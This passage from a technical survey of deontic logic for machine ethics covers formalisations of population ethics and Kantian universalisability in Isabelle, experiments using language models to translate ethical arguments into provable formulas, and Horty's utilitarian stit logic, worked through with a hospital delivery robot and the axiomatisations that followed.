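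Parent and Benzmüller translate the comparisons into permissions and obligations. "X is at least as good as Y" becomes "given X or Y, X is permitted", and "X is better than Y" adds that Y is forbidden. If the ranking of worlds is transitive, Sledgehammer derives a contradiction from the three claims. With "best" read as "optimal", the contradiction can also be derived by hand. By claim 2, some world x with population A+ is at least as good as every world with A. By claim 3, some world y with population B is at least as good as every world with A+ or B, including x. By transitivity, y is also at least as good as every world with A. So y is one of the best worlds with A or B, which means B is permitted given A or B. But claim 1 forbids B under the same condition.

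Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, respond by giving up the transitivity of "better than", which others find too radical. Parent and Benzmüller tested conditions weaker than transitivity. Quasi-transitivity requires only that "strictly better" be transitive, and acyclicity only that no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its start. An interval order lets "equally good" fail to be transitive, which can happen when each single difference is too small to notice.

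| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best = optimal | Best = maximal | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | contradiction in finite models | consistent |
| Interval order | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Transitivity | contradiction | contradiction in finite models | contradiction |
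| Transitivity, all worlds comparable | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

So one can accept all three claims without giving up transitivity altogether. The result for interval orders is interesting because the argument for the repugnant conclusion proceeds in many small steps, and one might have hoped to attribute the problem to differences too small to notice. The exception for infinite models is of little use to a program that ranks a finite list of outcomes, because it requires an endless series of ever better worlds with population B.

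Quasi-transitivity avoids the contradiction in fewer cases than it seems to. If all worlds are comparable, "optimal" and "maximal" mean the same, and the middle column shows a contradiction in every finite model. So with quasi-transitivity, the optimal reading avoids the contradiction in finite models only if some worlds cannot be compared. Acyclicity does not need incomparable worlds. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is exactly as good as A. All three claims hold, and no chain of strict improvements forms a circle. The drawback is that an agent willing to accept any change to something at least as good could move from A to A+, from A+ to B and back to A, without end.

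In the first model that Nitpick found for the three claims, populations A and A+ both exist in one of the three worlds, because none of the axioms excludes this. The consistency result still holds, since the example just given uses a separate world for each population. But any human reader takes for granted that A and A+ don't exist in the same world, and the omission of this assumption from the axioms became visible only in the printed model.

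Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether the encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

### Kant's universal law in the same prover

The method can encode ethical theories that do not rank outcomes by well-being. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds about 100 lines to an existing embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic to express Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which permits only those principles of action that one can will as a law for everyone. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh reads this as a ban on principles that would defeat their own purpose if everyone followed them. For example, if everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay loans, nobody would lend, so false promises would bring in no money.

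The formalisation has these parts:

- A maxim consists of circumstances c, an act a and a goal g: "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
- A person wills the maxim if he or she does a whenever c holds.
- The maxim is effective if g comes about exactly when the person wills it.
- It is not universalizable if it would be ineffective were everyone to will it.
- Axiom: a well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

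Singh added the restriction to well-formed maxims after experiments showed that, without it, maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" made the axiom inconsistent. With the restriction, Nitpick found a model of the whole system. Singh then proved that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible because a joke does not need to be believed, and that one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The system also passed all eight of Singh's tests of what a Kantian logic should do, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The underlying logic passed none, and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two. However, Singh used the tests while developing the system, so they are not an independent check.

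The definition of "well formed" seems to contain a serious translation error. It is meant to require that the circumstances do not already include the act or the goal. As printed, it requires c → g and c → a to both be false at every world. A conditional of this kind is false only where its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so for a well-formed maxim, the circumstances hold at every world and the person never performs the act. There is then no world where everyone wills the maxim, so "if everyone willed it, it would be ineffective" is automatically true. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim.

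The printed proof that lying is prohibited fits this diagnosis. Its premises include a definition of lying and the assumption that nobody believes a statement about which everyone lies, but the proof uses neither. The same steps would also prove that joking is prohibited, so the premises of the proof that joking is permissible probably contradict each other. Singh notes in a code comment that the proof in the murderer case does not use the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard. Isabelle checked these proofs, and they may well be correct, but they do not reproduce the Kantian arguments.

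Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a newer logic for the same principle, with proofs done by hand. An agent tests a maxim by willing both the maxim and its universal version, and the maxim is impermissible if this leads to a contradiction. For the false promise, the proof needs three facts: someone else also wants money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. Given these facts, the agent wills both that the false promise gets her the money and that it does not, which is a contradiction. Like Singh, Olson assumes that someone has already described the maxim properly. If "murder a rival candidate" were described as "destroy a collection of cells", the logic might permit it.

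### Language models as translators

Writing such formulas by hand takes expertise, so researchers have begun to use language models to write them. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) built a system in which a language model translates a short ethical argument into formulas and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. The system first checks the formulas for syntax errors and contradictions. If the proof fails, the language model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, and the system tries again, up to three times.

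They compared ordinary first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E and the logic of Carmo and Jones on 103 cases they collected for the purpose. Of these, 47 concern bioethics, and the rest cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between notions such as obligation and permission. The language models were GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both old by 2026 standards. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended in a proof.

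| Logic | All cases, DeepSeek | All cases, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek | Bioethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| SDL | 76.7 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Åqvist's system E | 60.2 | 51.5 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.2 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 83.0 |

First-order logic has no built-in link between obligation and permission, so the language model has to supply an extra axiom even to get from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it". First-order logic still did best on the ten common-sense cases, with 90 percent for DeepSeek and 80 percent for GPT-4o. SDL did best overall despite its paradoxes, perhaps because its formulas are simple to write. DeepSeek's formulas had syntax errors in 19.4 percent of cases with Carmo and Jones's logic and in 7.8 percent with SDL. With GPT-4o, Carmo and Jones's logic beat SDL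 in bioethics by three cases out of 47, which is weak evidence that the richer logic is better.

These percentages count proofs, and Farjami and colleagues did not measure how often a formula meant the same as its sentence. This matters because the language model can repair a failed proof by adding a premise. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to give it. After the first failure in SDL, GPT-4o proposed the premise that you ought to give the treatment when its benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against it no longer counts. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, yet the proof still failed. The proof succeeded only in Carmo and Jones's logic, after GPT-4o had added the premise that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence whenever a refusal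 is not autonomous. This premise is questionable as a general rule, because it would also apply to a confused patient who had refused the same treatment in writing while competent.

Translation errors that let a proof succeed are harder to notice than those that make it fail, and the check for contradictions catches only the crudest of them. For example, a language model could translate "if the patient refuses, you ought not to treat" as either r → O¬t or O(r → ¬t), both of which are grammatical and consistent. Once the patient has refused, the first yields a duty not to treat, while the second does not. Isabelle can't determine which meaning was intended because it receives only the formula.

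Benzmüller and colleagues use language models for first drafts in their logic courses, then run each draft through Sledgehammer and Nitpick to see whether it proves what it should or has an unintended countermodel. Their students still have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended meaning. Singh's proof suggests that a program could also compare an argument's premises with the facts its proof uses. If a proof that lying is wrong never uses the definition of lying, someone should reread the translation.

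## How utilities determine what an agent ought to do

In most of the systems described so far, a person or a language model writes the duties as formulas. Utilitarian stit logic instead computes them from the values of outcomes. The philosopher John Horty presented an early version in *Agency and obligation* (1996) and the full theory in his book *Agency and deontic logic* (2001). Like the best-worlds rule, the theory starts from a ranking, but it also specifies who is to act and what that agent can bring about alone. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) describes it as the deontic logic of utility maximization in systems whose future is not fixed.

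Suppose a delivery robot has to bring medicine to a ward. It can take the corridor, take the lift or wait at its dock. At the same moment a nurse either blocks the corridor with a bed or leaves it free, and neither knows what the other will do. This gives six possible courses of events, h1 to h6, each with an illustrative number for how good it is overall.

| | Nurse blocks the corridor | Nurse leaves it free |
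|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the corridor | h1: 2 | h2: 9 |
| Robot takes the lift | h3: 6 | h4: 6 |
| Robot waits | h5: 1 | h6: 7 |

### Moments, histories and actions

The theory represents time as a tree of moments, an idea that goes back to the logician Arthur Prior. The tree branches toward the future but never toward the past, so if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. A history is one complete branch, and H_m is the set of histories that pass through moment m. For the robot at its dock, H_m contains h1 to h6. (In a real ward, each cell of the table would contain many histories.)

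Because the future is open, a statement about it is true or false only relative to a moment and a history. "The robot will take the lift" is true at m/h3 and false at m/h1. A statement is settled at m if it is true at every history through m. The notation |A| stands for the set of histories through m where A is true.

An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has chosen:

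```
Robot:  Corridor = {h1, h2}    Lift = {h3, h4}    Wait = {h5, h6}
Nurse:  Block = {h1, h3, h5}   Free = {h2, h4, h6}
```

Every history through m belongs to exactly one action of each agent. The theory also requires agents to choose independently, so every combination of their choices must leave at least one history possible. If the bed blocked the robot from entering the corridor, h1 would not exist and the model would violate this requirement. The designer would then have to redescribe the action as "the robot heads for the corridor".

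### Two ways of seeing to it

The basic operator, cstit, takes its first letter from the philosopher Brian Chellas. Write r for the robot, ⊨ for "makes true", ⊆ for "is contained in", and Choice(h) for the action of the robot that contains h:

```
m/h ⊨ [r cstit: A]   iff   Choice(h) ⊆ |A|
```

The robot sees to it that A if A holds in every history that its action leaves open. In h2, for example, the robot sees to it that it leaves the dock, because it does so in both histories that its action leaves open, h1 and h2. It also travels down a free corridor in h2, but it does not see to it that it does, because the nurse could have blocked the corridor.

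Under this definition, an agent also sees to everything inevitable, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) studies an operator, dstit, with a further condition that rules this out:

```
m/h ⊨ [r dstit: A]   iff   Choice(h) ⊆ |A|  and  |A| ≠ H_m
```

Now A must be false in some history through m, so the outcome was not inevitable. McNamara, in his review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, doubts that agency requires this. He cites John Locke's prisoner, who stays in a room by choice without knowing that the door is locked. Perhaps a person who deliberates must believe there is an alternative, but whether there must really be one is controversial. A designer can largely avoid the dispute by counting every command the robot's motors could carry out as an option, even if a deterministic program will always select the same one.

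Both operators set a high standard for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an assassin who shoots someone on a windy day. Because a gust could have blown the bullet off course, in stit logic the assassin did not see to it that the victim was hit, even though the bullet hit. This makes stit logic a poor tool for assigning blame. The high standard is easier to defend for obligations, because it seems unfair to require an agent to guarantee something that depends on the wind. But if any visitor could stop the robot on the way, the robot cannot be obligated to see to it that the medicine arrives. The designer has to choose an obligation within the robot's control, such as setting off.

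### What ought to be and what the robot ought to do

Horty gives each history a real number, its history value, which is the same at every moment and for every agent. He first defines an impersonal ought, "it ought to be that A". If some history has the highest value, the definition is:

```
m/h ⊨ O A   iff   A is true at every history in H_m of highest value
```

This is the best-worlds rule applied to the futures that are still possible, and all the axioms of SDL hold. McNamara objects to the restriction to possible futures. If it is already settled that some children will die of starvation, under this definition it cannot be true that these deaths ought not to happen.

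In the robot's table, h2 is the only best history, so it ought to be that the nurse leaves the corridor free and the robot takes it. Under the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, it follows that the robot ought to take the corridor, because "the robot ought to do x" means the same as "it ought to be that the robot does x". In symbols, the robot's duty is then O[r cstit: A].

Horty's gambling problem is a counterexample to the reduction. You can keep five dollars or stake them on a bet that pays ten dollars if you win and nothing if you lose. Winning is the best outcome and requires gambling, so it ought to be that you gamble. It doesn't follow that you ought to gamble, because you may end up with nothing. Similarly, the robot may end up with 2 if it takes the corridor, although the lift was certain to give 6. Bartha (2002), in a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it doubly strange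 that the probabilities make no difference. If the nurse blocked the corridor on 99 days out of 100, taking it would be worth 2.07 on average, but it would still be true that it ought to be that the robot takes it.

Bartha also points out that the gambling story is flawed because a utilitarian has to count the bookie's money as well. Every outcome then has the same total, so winning is no longer the best outcome. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. The robot's table avoids this problem if its numbers include everyone's welfare.

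McNamara's objection is more serious. The argument moves from "it ought to be that the robot takes a free corridor" to "it ought to be that the robot takes the corridor", an instance of closure, the principle behind Ross's paradox. Someone who rejects closure for "ought to be" can keep the reduction but has to replace the best-histories definition, because closure follows from it. The gambling problem is decisive for a program that uses this definition.

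The philosopher Peter Geach had criticised the reduction earlier. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if one ought to be the case, the other ought to be too. Under the reduction, Fred would therefore have a duty to dance with Ginger only if she had a duty to dance with him. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" can be true without "Ginger sees to it that they dance" being true. McNamara finds the reply odd, because Fred cannot guarantee a dance that Ginger is able to refuse. In Horty's model of the case, neither of them can refuse.

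*Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example without gambling in which an impersonal ought and a duty differ. If Albert does his best, the value is 8 if he wins a medal and 5 if he does not. If he takes it easy, the value is 2. It ought to be that he wins, but he cannot guarantee this, so he ought to see to it that he does his best.

### Comparing actions state by state

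Horty's solution is to rank actions as well as histories. He begins with a way to compare any two sets of histories, X and Y:

```
X ≤ Y   iff   Value(h) ≤ Value(h') for every h in X and every h' in Y
```

Applied directly to actions, this comparison is too strict. The corridor gives the robot 2 or 9 and waiting gives it 1 or 7, so Wait ≤ Corridor fails because 7 is greater than 2. Yet the corridor is better whatever the nurse does. Horty therefore compares the two actions separately for each background state, that is, for each combination of the other agents' simultaneous choices. As *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains, an agent cannot influence these choices, so it can treat them like a state of nature. Here the background states are Block and Free. With ∩ for the histories that two sets share, the definitions are:

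```
K ≤ K'    iff   K ∩ S ≤ K' ∩ S for every background state S
K < K'    iff   K ≤ K' and not K' ≤ K
Optimal   =     the actions K such that no available K' has K < K'
```

If K < K', then K' dominates K. The corridor dominates waiting, because 2 is greater than 1 and 9 is greater than 7. The lift does not dominate waiting, since waiting is better when the corridor is free. Nor does either route dominate the other, because the lift is better when the nurse blocks the corridor and worse when she doesn't. The optimal actions are therefore Corridor and Lift. The dominance ought requires whatever all the optimal actions guarantee:

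```
m/h ⊨ ⊙[r cstit: A]   iff   K ⊆ |A| for every K in Optimal
```

The corridor and the lift both guarantee that the robot leaves the dock, so it ought to leave now. Because both routes are optimal, it has no obligation to take one rather than the other. This solves the gambling problem, because neither gambling nor refraining dominates the other.

The axioms of SDL also hold for the dominance ought. An agent with finitely many actions always has at least one optimal action, and this action guarantees everything the agent ought to see to. So the agent can do everything it ought to do with a single action. Two agents' obligations cannot conflict either. If the robot could guarantee A and the nurse could guarantee ¬A, no history would contain both actions, but independence requires one that does.

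It can be true that an agent ought to do something but false that it ought to be that the agent does it. Suppose the value of h6, where the robot waits and the corridor is free, is 9 instead of 7. The corridor still dominates waiting because of the blocked case, so the robot ought to leave. But the robot waits in h6, which is now one of the best histories, so it is false that it ought to be that the robot leaves. With finitely many actions, the two oughts can never require opposite things, because some optimal action always contains a best history.

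"Ought" needs a more careful definition when an agent has infinitely many options. If the agent may pick any whole number and larger numbers are always better, for example, no pick is optimal. For an obligation to bring about A, Horty therefore requires in *Agency and Deontic Logic* that every action that fails to guarantee A is dominated by one that does, and that every action at least as good as the dominating one also guarantees A. Murakami (2007) works through the number example in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*. The agent ought to pick a number above 2, but has no obligation to pick an even one, because every even number is followed by a better odd one. It likewise ought to pick a number above any given number, and it cannot fulfil all these obligations at once. A robot with a finite list of commands does not have this problem.

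Only the order of the values matters in these definitions, so the designer does not have to know whether a quick delivery is worth 9 or 900. But the robot would have no obligation to prefer the corridor to a lift that always gives 6, even if the corridor were worth 5.9 when blocked and 900 when free.

### Luck that belongs to no one

McNamara noticed that, under this ordering, a set of histories is at least as good as itself only if all its histories have the same value. For example, a set with values 9 and 6 is not at least as good as itself, because 9 is not less than or equal to 6. This matters whenever chance affects the outcome after all the agents have chosen.

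Suppose the corridor floor may be wet, which lowers the utility by 3 points whenever the robot uses the free corridor, now or later. If the corridor is free, taking it is worth 9 on a dry floor or 6 on a wet one, and waiting is worth 7 or 4. The definition compares every pair of values, and because 7 is greater than 6, taking the corridor no longer dominates waiting. The robot therefore no longer ought to leave, even though leaving is better whether the floor is dry or wet.

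The designer can restore the obligation by treating the floor as another agent that "chooses" to be wet or dry. This gives four background states, and taking the corridor is better than waiting in each of them. Whether the robot has an obligation in the same ward can therefore depend on how the designer represents chance.

### Obligations under a condition

The conditional form, which I give here as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, state it, is:

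```
m/h ⊨ ⊙([r cstit: A]/B)   iff   K ⊆ |A| for every K in Optimal/|B|
```

Optimal/|B| contains the actions that are optimal if one ignores every history where B is false. Given that the nurse blocks the corridor, only the first column of the table counts, where the values are 2, 6 and 1, so the robot ought to take the lift. Given that she leaves the corridor free, the values are 9, 6 and 7, so the robot ought to take the corridor.

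O(p/p) is always true in Åqvist's system E, but it can be false here. Even given that the nurse blocks the corridor, the robot has no obligation to see to it that she does, because taking the lift does not guarantee that she blocks it.

The conditional obligation also differs from "if B, then the robot ought to see to it that A". The nurse blocks the corridor in h1, but this is not yet settled at m, and the robot's unconditional options still include both routes. Once B holds in every history through the current moment, there are no histories left to ignore, and the conditional obligation becomes an ordinary one. The ranking of worlds did not determine when the surgeon Jones's failure to operate becomes final. In the tree, it is final at the first moment from which no history leads to the operation. The tree also guides an agent after a bad choice, because the theory then compares only the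 histories that remain.

Horty shows that an obligation can hold under each of two conditions, one of which must be true, without holding unconditionally. Suppose the table is changed so that waiting is worth 5 if the nurse blocks the corridor and 8 if she does not. The lift is still best if the corridor is blocked, and the corridor is still best if it is free, so the robot ought to leave given either condition. But neither route dominates waiting, since waiting is better than the corridor when the corridor is blocked and better than the lift when it is free. The robot therefore has no obligation to leave if it does not know what the nurse will do.

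This verdict seems right because waiting is a reasonable hedge, even though it is never the best action in hindsight. If the nurse were equally likely to do either, waiting would be worth 6.5 on average, compared with 6 for the lift and 5.5 for the corridor.

### Judging the robot by what the nurse in fact does

Horty contrasts his account with what he calls orthodox act utilitarianism, which judges each action against the background state that actually occurs. Let State(h) be the combination of choices that the other agents make in h:

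```
Orthodox ought at m/h:   K ⊆ |A| for every K in Optimal/State(h)
```

In h1, where the robot takes the corridor and the nurse blocks it, the robot violates its orthodox obligation to take the lift, but it violates no dominance ought because the corridor was one of its optimal actions. McNamara thinks the distinction may explain why people waver about cases of moral luck, where the right choice seems to depend on what others independently do. One can sensibly say both that the robot made a defensible choice and that the lift would have been the right one.

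Neither ought implies the other. If waiting is worth 5 and 8, the robot has an orthodox obligation to leave in every history but no dominance ought to leave. If h6 is worth 9 in the original table, the robot has a dominance ought to leave but no orthodox obligation to leave when the corridor turns out to be free, because waiting then does as well as taking the corridor.

A robot cannot choose its actions by the orthodox ought unless it knows what the nurse is doing. The dominance ought is the same in every history through the moment, so the robot can compute it before acting if it knows its own options and their values. Neither definition includes knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) adds it to solve three puzzles of Horty's, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) also adds beliefs.

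### Side effects become duties

Suppose the robot's motor wakes a patient beside the dock whenever the robot leaves. Both optimal actions guarantee that the patient wakes, so the robot ought to see to it that the patient wakes. This sounds wrong even to someone who agrees that the robot ought to leave.

Requiring dstit would remove trivial obligations, such as the duty to see to it that the sun rises. It would not remove this obligation, because the patient would have stayed asleep if the robot had waited. It would also leave in place a version of Ross's paradox, which Murakami derives in stit logic from the principle that ought implies ability.

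A utilitarian can reply that the value of leaving already includes the disturbance, and that the awkward sentence merely describes a bad side effect of the right action. As with Ross's paradox, this causes a problem only if a planner treats each derived obligation as a separate goal, because the robot might then sound its alarm and stay at the dock.

The difficulty arises because the model assigns a single number to a whole history. That number does not show that the medicine made the history better and the noise made it worse. As McNamara notes, the model also does not represent intentions, so it cannot distinguish the robot's purpose from its side effects. A designer who cares about the difference has to list the relevant effects separately and derive obligations only about those.

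### Dominance is often silent

McNamara's main objection is that the theory yields far too few obligations. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At every intersection, another driver could run a red light and kill you. Staying at home is better than being killed, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and under the theory you have no obligation to keep your promise. The same problem arises for the robot if any visitor could trip over it.

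The problem grows with the number of other agents, because one action dominates another only if it is at least as good in every background state. If values were drawn at random without ties, one of two actions would dominate the other with probability 1/2 for two states, but only 1/512 for ten. Ten other agents with two options each produce 1,024 states. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real values are not random and good actions tend to be good in many states at once, but a single exceptional state is still enough to remove an obligation.

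An agent's own later choices can have the same effect. In Zimmerman's wedding example, accepting the invitation leads to a utility of 10 or 0, depending on how the man later behaves, and declining leads to 5. Neither action dominates, so he has no obligation to accept or to decline. Possibilists and actualists would both object. Horty's last chapter sketches an extension to sequences of actions and briefly discusses both positions.

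Horty avoids probabilities because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless for other agents' choices. McNamara grants that dominance may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about what others will do. But drivers usually know more than that, even if they cannot quantify it. McNamara admits that nobody has explained what people rely on in such cases and regards this as a challenge for decision theory in general.

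A designer can supply some of the missing knowledge as a condition. For example, if other drivers stop at red lights and nothing else can go wrong, you ought to keep the appointment. In the hospital example, the nurse's leaving the corridor free gives a better outcome if the robot takes the corridor or waits, and an equally good one if it takes the lift. She therefore has a dominance ought to leave it free. If the robot may assume that she does what she ought, it ought to take the corridor. This assumption helps only to the extent that people do what they ought, and the nurse has never seen the table of utilities that determines what she ought to do. The other obvious remedy is to use numerical probabilities, as logics based on expected utility do.

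### One scale for everyone

The nurse's obligation also depends on the assumption that the six numbers already include every relevant reason. If she has a good reason to leave the bed in the corridor, it counts only if the designer has included it in them. Bartha regards the single scale as a serious limitation because it cannot represent conflict between an individual's welfare and the welfare of all. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Describing this requires two values for each outcome, one per person.

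A shared scale does not guarantee good coordination either. Horty proves that if a group's joint action is optimal in the orthodox sense, then so is each member's action, but the table shows that the converse fails. If the nurse blocks the corridor, the robot does best by taking the lift. If the robot takes the lift, the nurse does equally well by blocking the corridor or leaving it free. Neither agent can improve on the resulting value of 6 by acting differently alone, although together they could have reached 9.

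Bartha proposes letting each agent rank the histories for itself, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep a single scale for all agents because they model cars that all follow the same rules to avoid collisions. A shared scale is at least plausible for such cars, but less so for a hospital in which patients, nurses and administrators want different things.

According to Murakami, giving each agent its own values leaves the axioms of her version of the logic unchanged. A prover that uses only these axioms would therefore derive the same theorems whether or not agents have their own values. The choice matters when someone assigns the numbers for a particular ward, because they have to decide whose interests the 9 represents.

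## Axioms and decision procedures for the utilitarian logic

Horty's definitions state when an agent has an obligation, but a theorem prover needs axioms or rules of proof to reason with. Yuko Murakami supplied axioms for the dominance ought, which requires whatever all of an agent's undominated actions guarantee. They cover a single moment of choice and have no operators for the past or future. A shorter notation helps here:

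- □A: A is settled.
- ◇A: A is possible, so it is true at one or more histories through the moment.
- [r]A: the robot r sees to it that A, in the sense of cstit.
- ⊙r A: the robot ought to see to it that A, short for ⊙[r cstit: A].

### Murakami's axioms

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* restates the axioms in roughly this form, where n is the nurse and ∧ stands for "and":

```
Settled truth       □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
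                    □A → A
                    ◇A → □◇A

Agency              [r](A → B) → ([r]A → [r]B)
                    [r]A → A
                    ¬[r]A → [r]¬[r]A
                    □A → [r]A

Independence        (◇[r]A ∧ ◇[n]B) → ◇([r]A ∧ [n]B)

Ought               ⊙r(A → B) → (⊙r A → ⊙r B)
                    □A → ⊙r A
                    ◇⊙r A → □⊙r A
                    □([r]A → [r]B) → (⊙r A → ⊙r B)

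Ought implies can   ⊙r A → ◇[r]A
```

The axiom system also includes the truths of propositional logic and two rules. B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A.

The axioms for settled truth imply that whatever is settled is true, and that whatever is possible at a moment is possible whichever history turns out to be actual. The agency axioms have the same form because what the robot sees to is the same in all histories within one action. For example, if the robot's action leaves open whether the medicine arrives, it does so in every history within that action. The last agency axiom is that an agent sees to everything inevitable, a familiar oddity of cstit.

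The independence axiom requires agents to choose independently. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) showed in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that [r][n]A is then equivalent to □A. The robot r can see to it that the nurse n sees to A only if A was settled anyway, because each of the nurse's actions remains open whatever the robot does. The logic therefore can't represent, at a single moment, a robot giving a nurse an order she can't refuse.

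The first ought axiom comes from SDL. The next two make settled truths obligatory and give the robot the same obligations in every history through the moment. The fourth, closure for actions, says that if every action that guarantees A also guarantees B, then a robot that ought to see to A also ought to see to B. The duty to wake the patient came from this axiom.

The last axiom ties duties to what the agent can guarantee. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) compares ten readings of "ought implies can", including this one. Weaker readings require only that the obligatory thing be possible, perhaps by luck. The strongest requires that the agent could also guarantee the opposite. Horty's logic is in between, so a robot may have a duty that it cannot violate.

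SDL's axiom against conflicting obligations is now a theorem. If the robot ought to see to A and to ¬A, the first ought axiom gives it a duty to see to both, and the last axiom would then make a contradiction possible. By the same reasoning, the logic cannot describe a robot with more duties than it can fulfil. If a designer's code requires the robot to be in ward 1 and in ward 2 at noon, and it is settled that the robot can't be in both, the premises are inconsistent.

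### What Murakami proved about them

A formula is valid if it is true at every moment and history of every model. A set of axioms is sound if every theorem is valid and complete if every valid formula is a theorem. A logic is decidable if some program, given any formula, stops and correctly reports whether it is valid. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, credits Murakami with proving that the logic of the dominance ought has a sound and complete set of axioms and is decidable.

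Soundness guarantees that any conclusion proved about the robot's duties is true if the premises are. Completeness guarantees that if no proof exists, there is a countermodel. In proving completeness, Murakami found that every formula the axioms do not refute is true in a finite model whose histories have only the values 0 and 1. The logic is therefore decidable, though by a procedure that is impractical for a robot. One program lists all proofs while another lists all finite two-valued models and looks for one where the formula is false, and eventually one of them succeeds.

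Two values are enough. The delivery robot's table had the values 2, 9, 6, 6, 1 and 7. If we replace each with 1 where the robot takes either route and the corridor is free, and with 0 otherwise, the corridor and the lift still tie as the robot's optimal actions, and the nurse still ought to leave the corridor free. No formula in Murakami's language changes its truth value. The change would show only in conditional obligations, which her language leaves out. Given that the nurse blocks the corridor, the robot ought to take the lift under the old values, but all three of its actions tie under the new ones.

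### The same logic without utilities

Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon went a step further in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* and removed the numbers. A frame is a model without the record of which basic statements are true. In their neutral frames, each agent has a set of ideal worlds at each moment, where a world is one history taken at that moment. Four conditions apply:

- An agent's ideal worlds lie within the moment.
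- They are the same from the standpoint of every world at that moment.
- They come in whole actions, so no action contains both ideal and other worlds.
- At least one of the agent's actions is ideal.

The robot ought to see to it that A if A is true at all of the robot's ideal worlds. This is SDL's truth condition with a separate set of ideal worlds for each agent.

Van Berkel and Lyon proved that the same formulas are valid on neutral frames and on frames with utilities. To turn a neutral frame into a utilitarian one, they assign a number to each world under three conditions. If the other agents' choices are held fixed, an agent's ideal worlds must be worth at least as much as the others, and they must all be worth the same. Worlds where every agent acts ideally must be worth strictly more than all other worlds at that moment. The simplest assignment gives 1 to the worlds where every agent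 acts ideally and 0 to all others. Each agent's ideal actions then dominate its non-ideal ones, because they do better when everyone else acts ideally and no worse otherwise. Independence guarantees that it is possible for everyone else to act ideally.

The equivalence is about which formulas are valid and does not match individual frames with each other. In Murakami's number example, the agent has no optimal choice, so no choice can be marked as ideal. Each formula true of that agent is still true in some neutral model.

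The utilities need not measure anyone's welfare, as an example from *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) shows. Jade and Kai are cycling toward each other, and each can keep left or right. They crash if one keeps left and the other right. British law requires both to keep left, so a neutral frame marks keeping left as ideal for each of them. For utilities to give Jade the same duty, keeping left must dominate keeping right even when Kai keeps right. In that case she crashes by keeping left and passes safely by keeping right, so the crash must have at least as much utility as the safe pass. If the utilities do measure welfare, say 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash, neither choice dominates, and Jade has no dominance ought to keep left.

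Murakami's axioms describe the form of an agent's obligations, which could equally come from a traffic code or a list of commands. The logic is utilitarian because of its model, which contains the numbers and the rule that turns them into optimal actions. A prover that has only the axioms may therefore be called utilitarian without taking anyone's welfare into account. For example, it can't work out from the ward's table that the robot should leave its dock. A designer has to compute the optimal actions first and enter the resulting duties as premises, or check the duties directly in a model.

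### Two values are too few once time passes

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* also adds operators for past and future, and two-valued models cause a problem there. Horty and Murakami give each complete history a fixed value. Suppose the only values are 0 and 1, and the robot is the only agent, can either deliver the medicine or wait, and ought to deliver it. Then delivering dominates waiting, so no history where the robot waits can be worth more than any history where it delivers. This means that either all the histories where it waits are worth 0 or all the histories where it delivers are worth 1.

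If waiting always leads to 0, all the histories open to a robot that has waited are equal in value, so its later actions tie and nothing is obligatory except what is settled. This never changes, because the histories through a later moment are always among those through an earlier one. The robot therefore can't acquire a duty to tell the ward that the medicine is late, which is the kind of contrary-to-duty obligation that Chisholm's paradox is about. Similarly, if delivering always leads to 1, a robot that delivers can never again have a duty it could break.

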